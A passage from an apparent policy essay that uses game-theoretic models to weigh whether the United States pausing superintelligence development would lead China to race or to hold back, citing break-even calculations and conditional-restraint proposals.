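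The equations of Roussel and colleagues can be used to test this reply, because they give the rival's gain from racing both when the other side races and when it pauses. Suppose d is 0.5 for the rival. If the two states are level, racing gains the rival 0.11 when the other side races but only 0.04 when it pauses. A pause therefore lowers the rival's incentive to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim, but not by enough to make it stop. If the rival is behind and would have only a 10% chance of winning when both states race, a pause by the leader raises its incentive. Racing then gains the rival 0.03 when the leader races and 0.07 when the leader pauses, because the pause gives it a real chance of winning. With these inputs, a pause by the leader raises this rival's incentive whenever its d is below about 0.72.

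The reply is therefore strongest against a rival that races out of fear and weakest against one that sees a chance to get ahead. China could be either. Chris McGuire says China believes it can catch up, which suggests that it sees such a chance, but a "fast follow" strategy suggests that Beijing isn't trying to finish first. If Chinese companies also depend on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and China would have less chance to get ahead than the equations imply.

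Katzke and Futerman describe how a leader could avoid offering such an opening by promising to hold back only as long as its rival does. This gives the rival a reason to stop and removes the reward for sprinting. They warn that no promise is likely to outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so each side would need to see what the other was doing. The leader would also need to keep its chips, staff and data centres in place so that it could restart quickly. That would reassure its own generals but make its restraint look temporary to the other side.

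Restraint can be the better choice even when a state is unsure whether its rival will hold back too. The main example of the break-even calculation assumes a 20% risk of losing control in a race. In that example, holding back is better than racing as long as it leaves the rival with less than about a 51% chance of building superintelligence. Race advocates who accept those figures have to show that China would probably go ahead even if the United States stopped, not just that it might.

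Even if its rival were certain to race, a state level with that rival would do better in the model to pause if d were above 0.90, and a state with a 90% chance of winning would do better to pause if d were above 0.49. Both results assume that a careful builder runs no risk. If a pause slowed a state just as much but only halved the 15% risk, the state with a 90% chance of winning would need a d of about 0.75 for pausing to be the better choice.

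Nobody has yet seen how Beijing would respond to a long American pause. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and private companies made them for their own reasons while American chip controls stayed in force, so China's leaders had little cause to treat them as an offer. Until one government holds back for longer and more visibly, both can go on believing that the other would race anyway, and each will see the other's preparations as proof.
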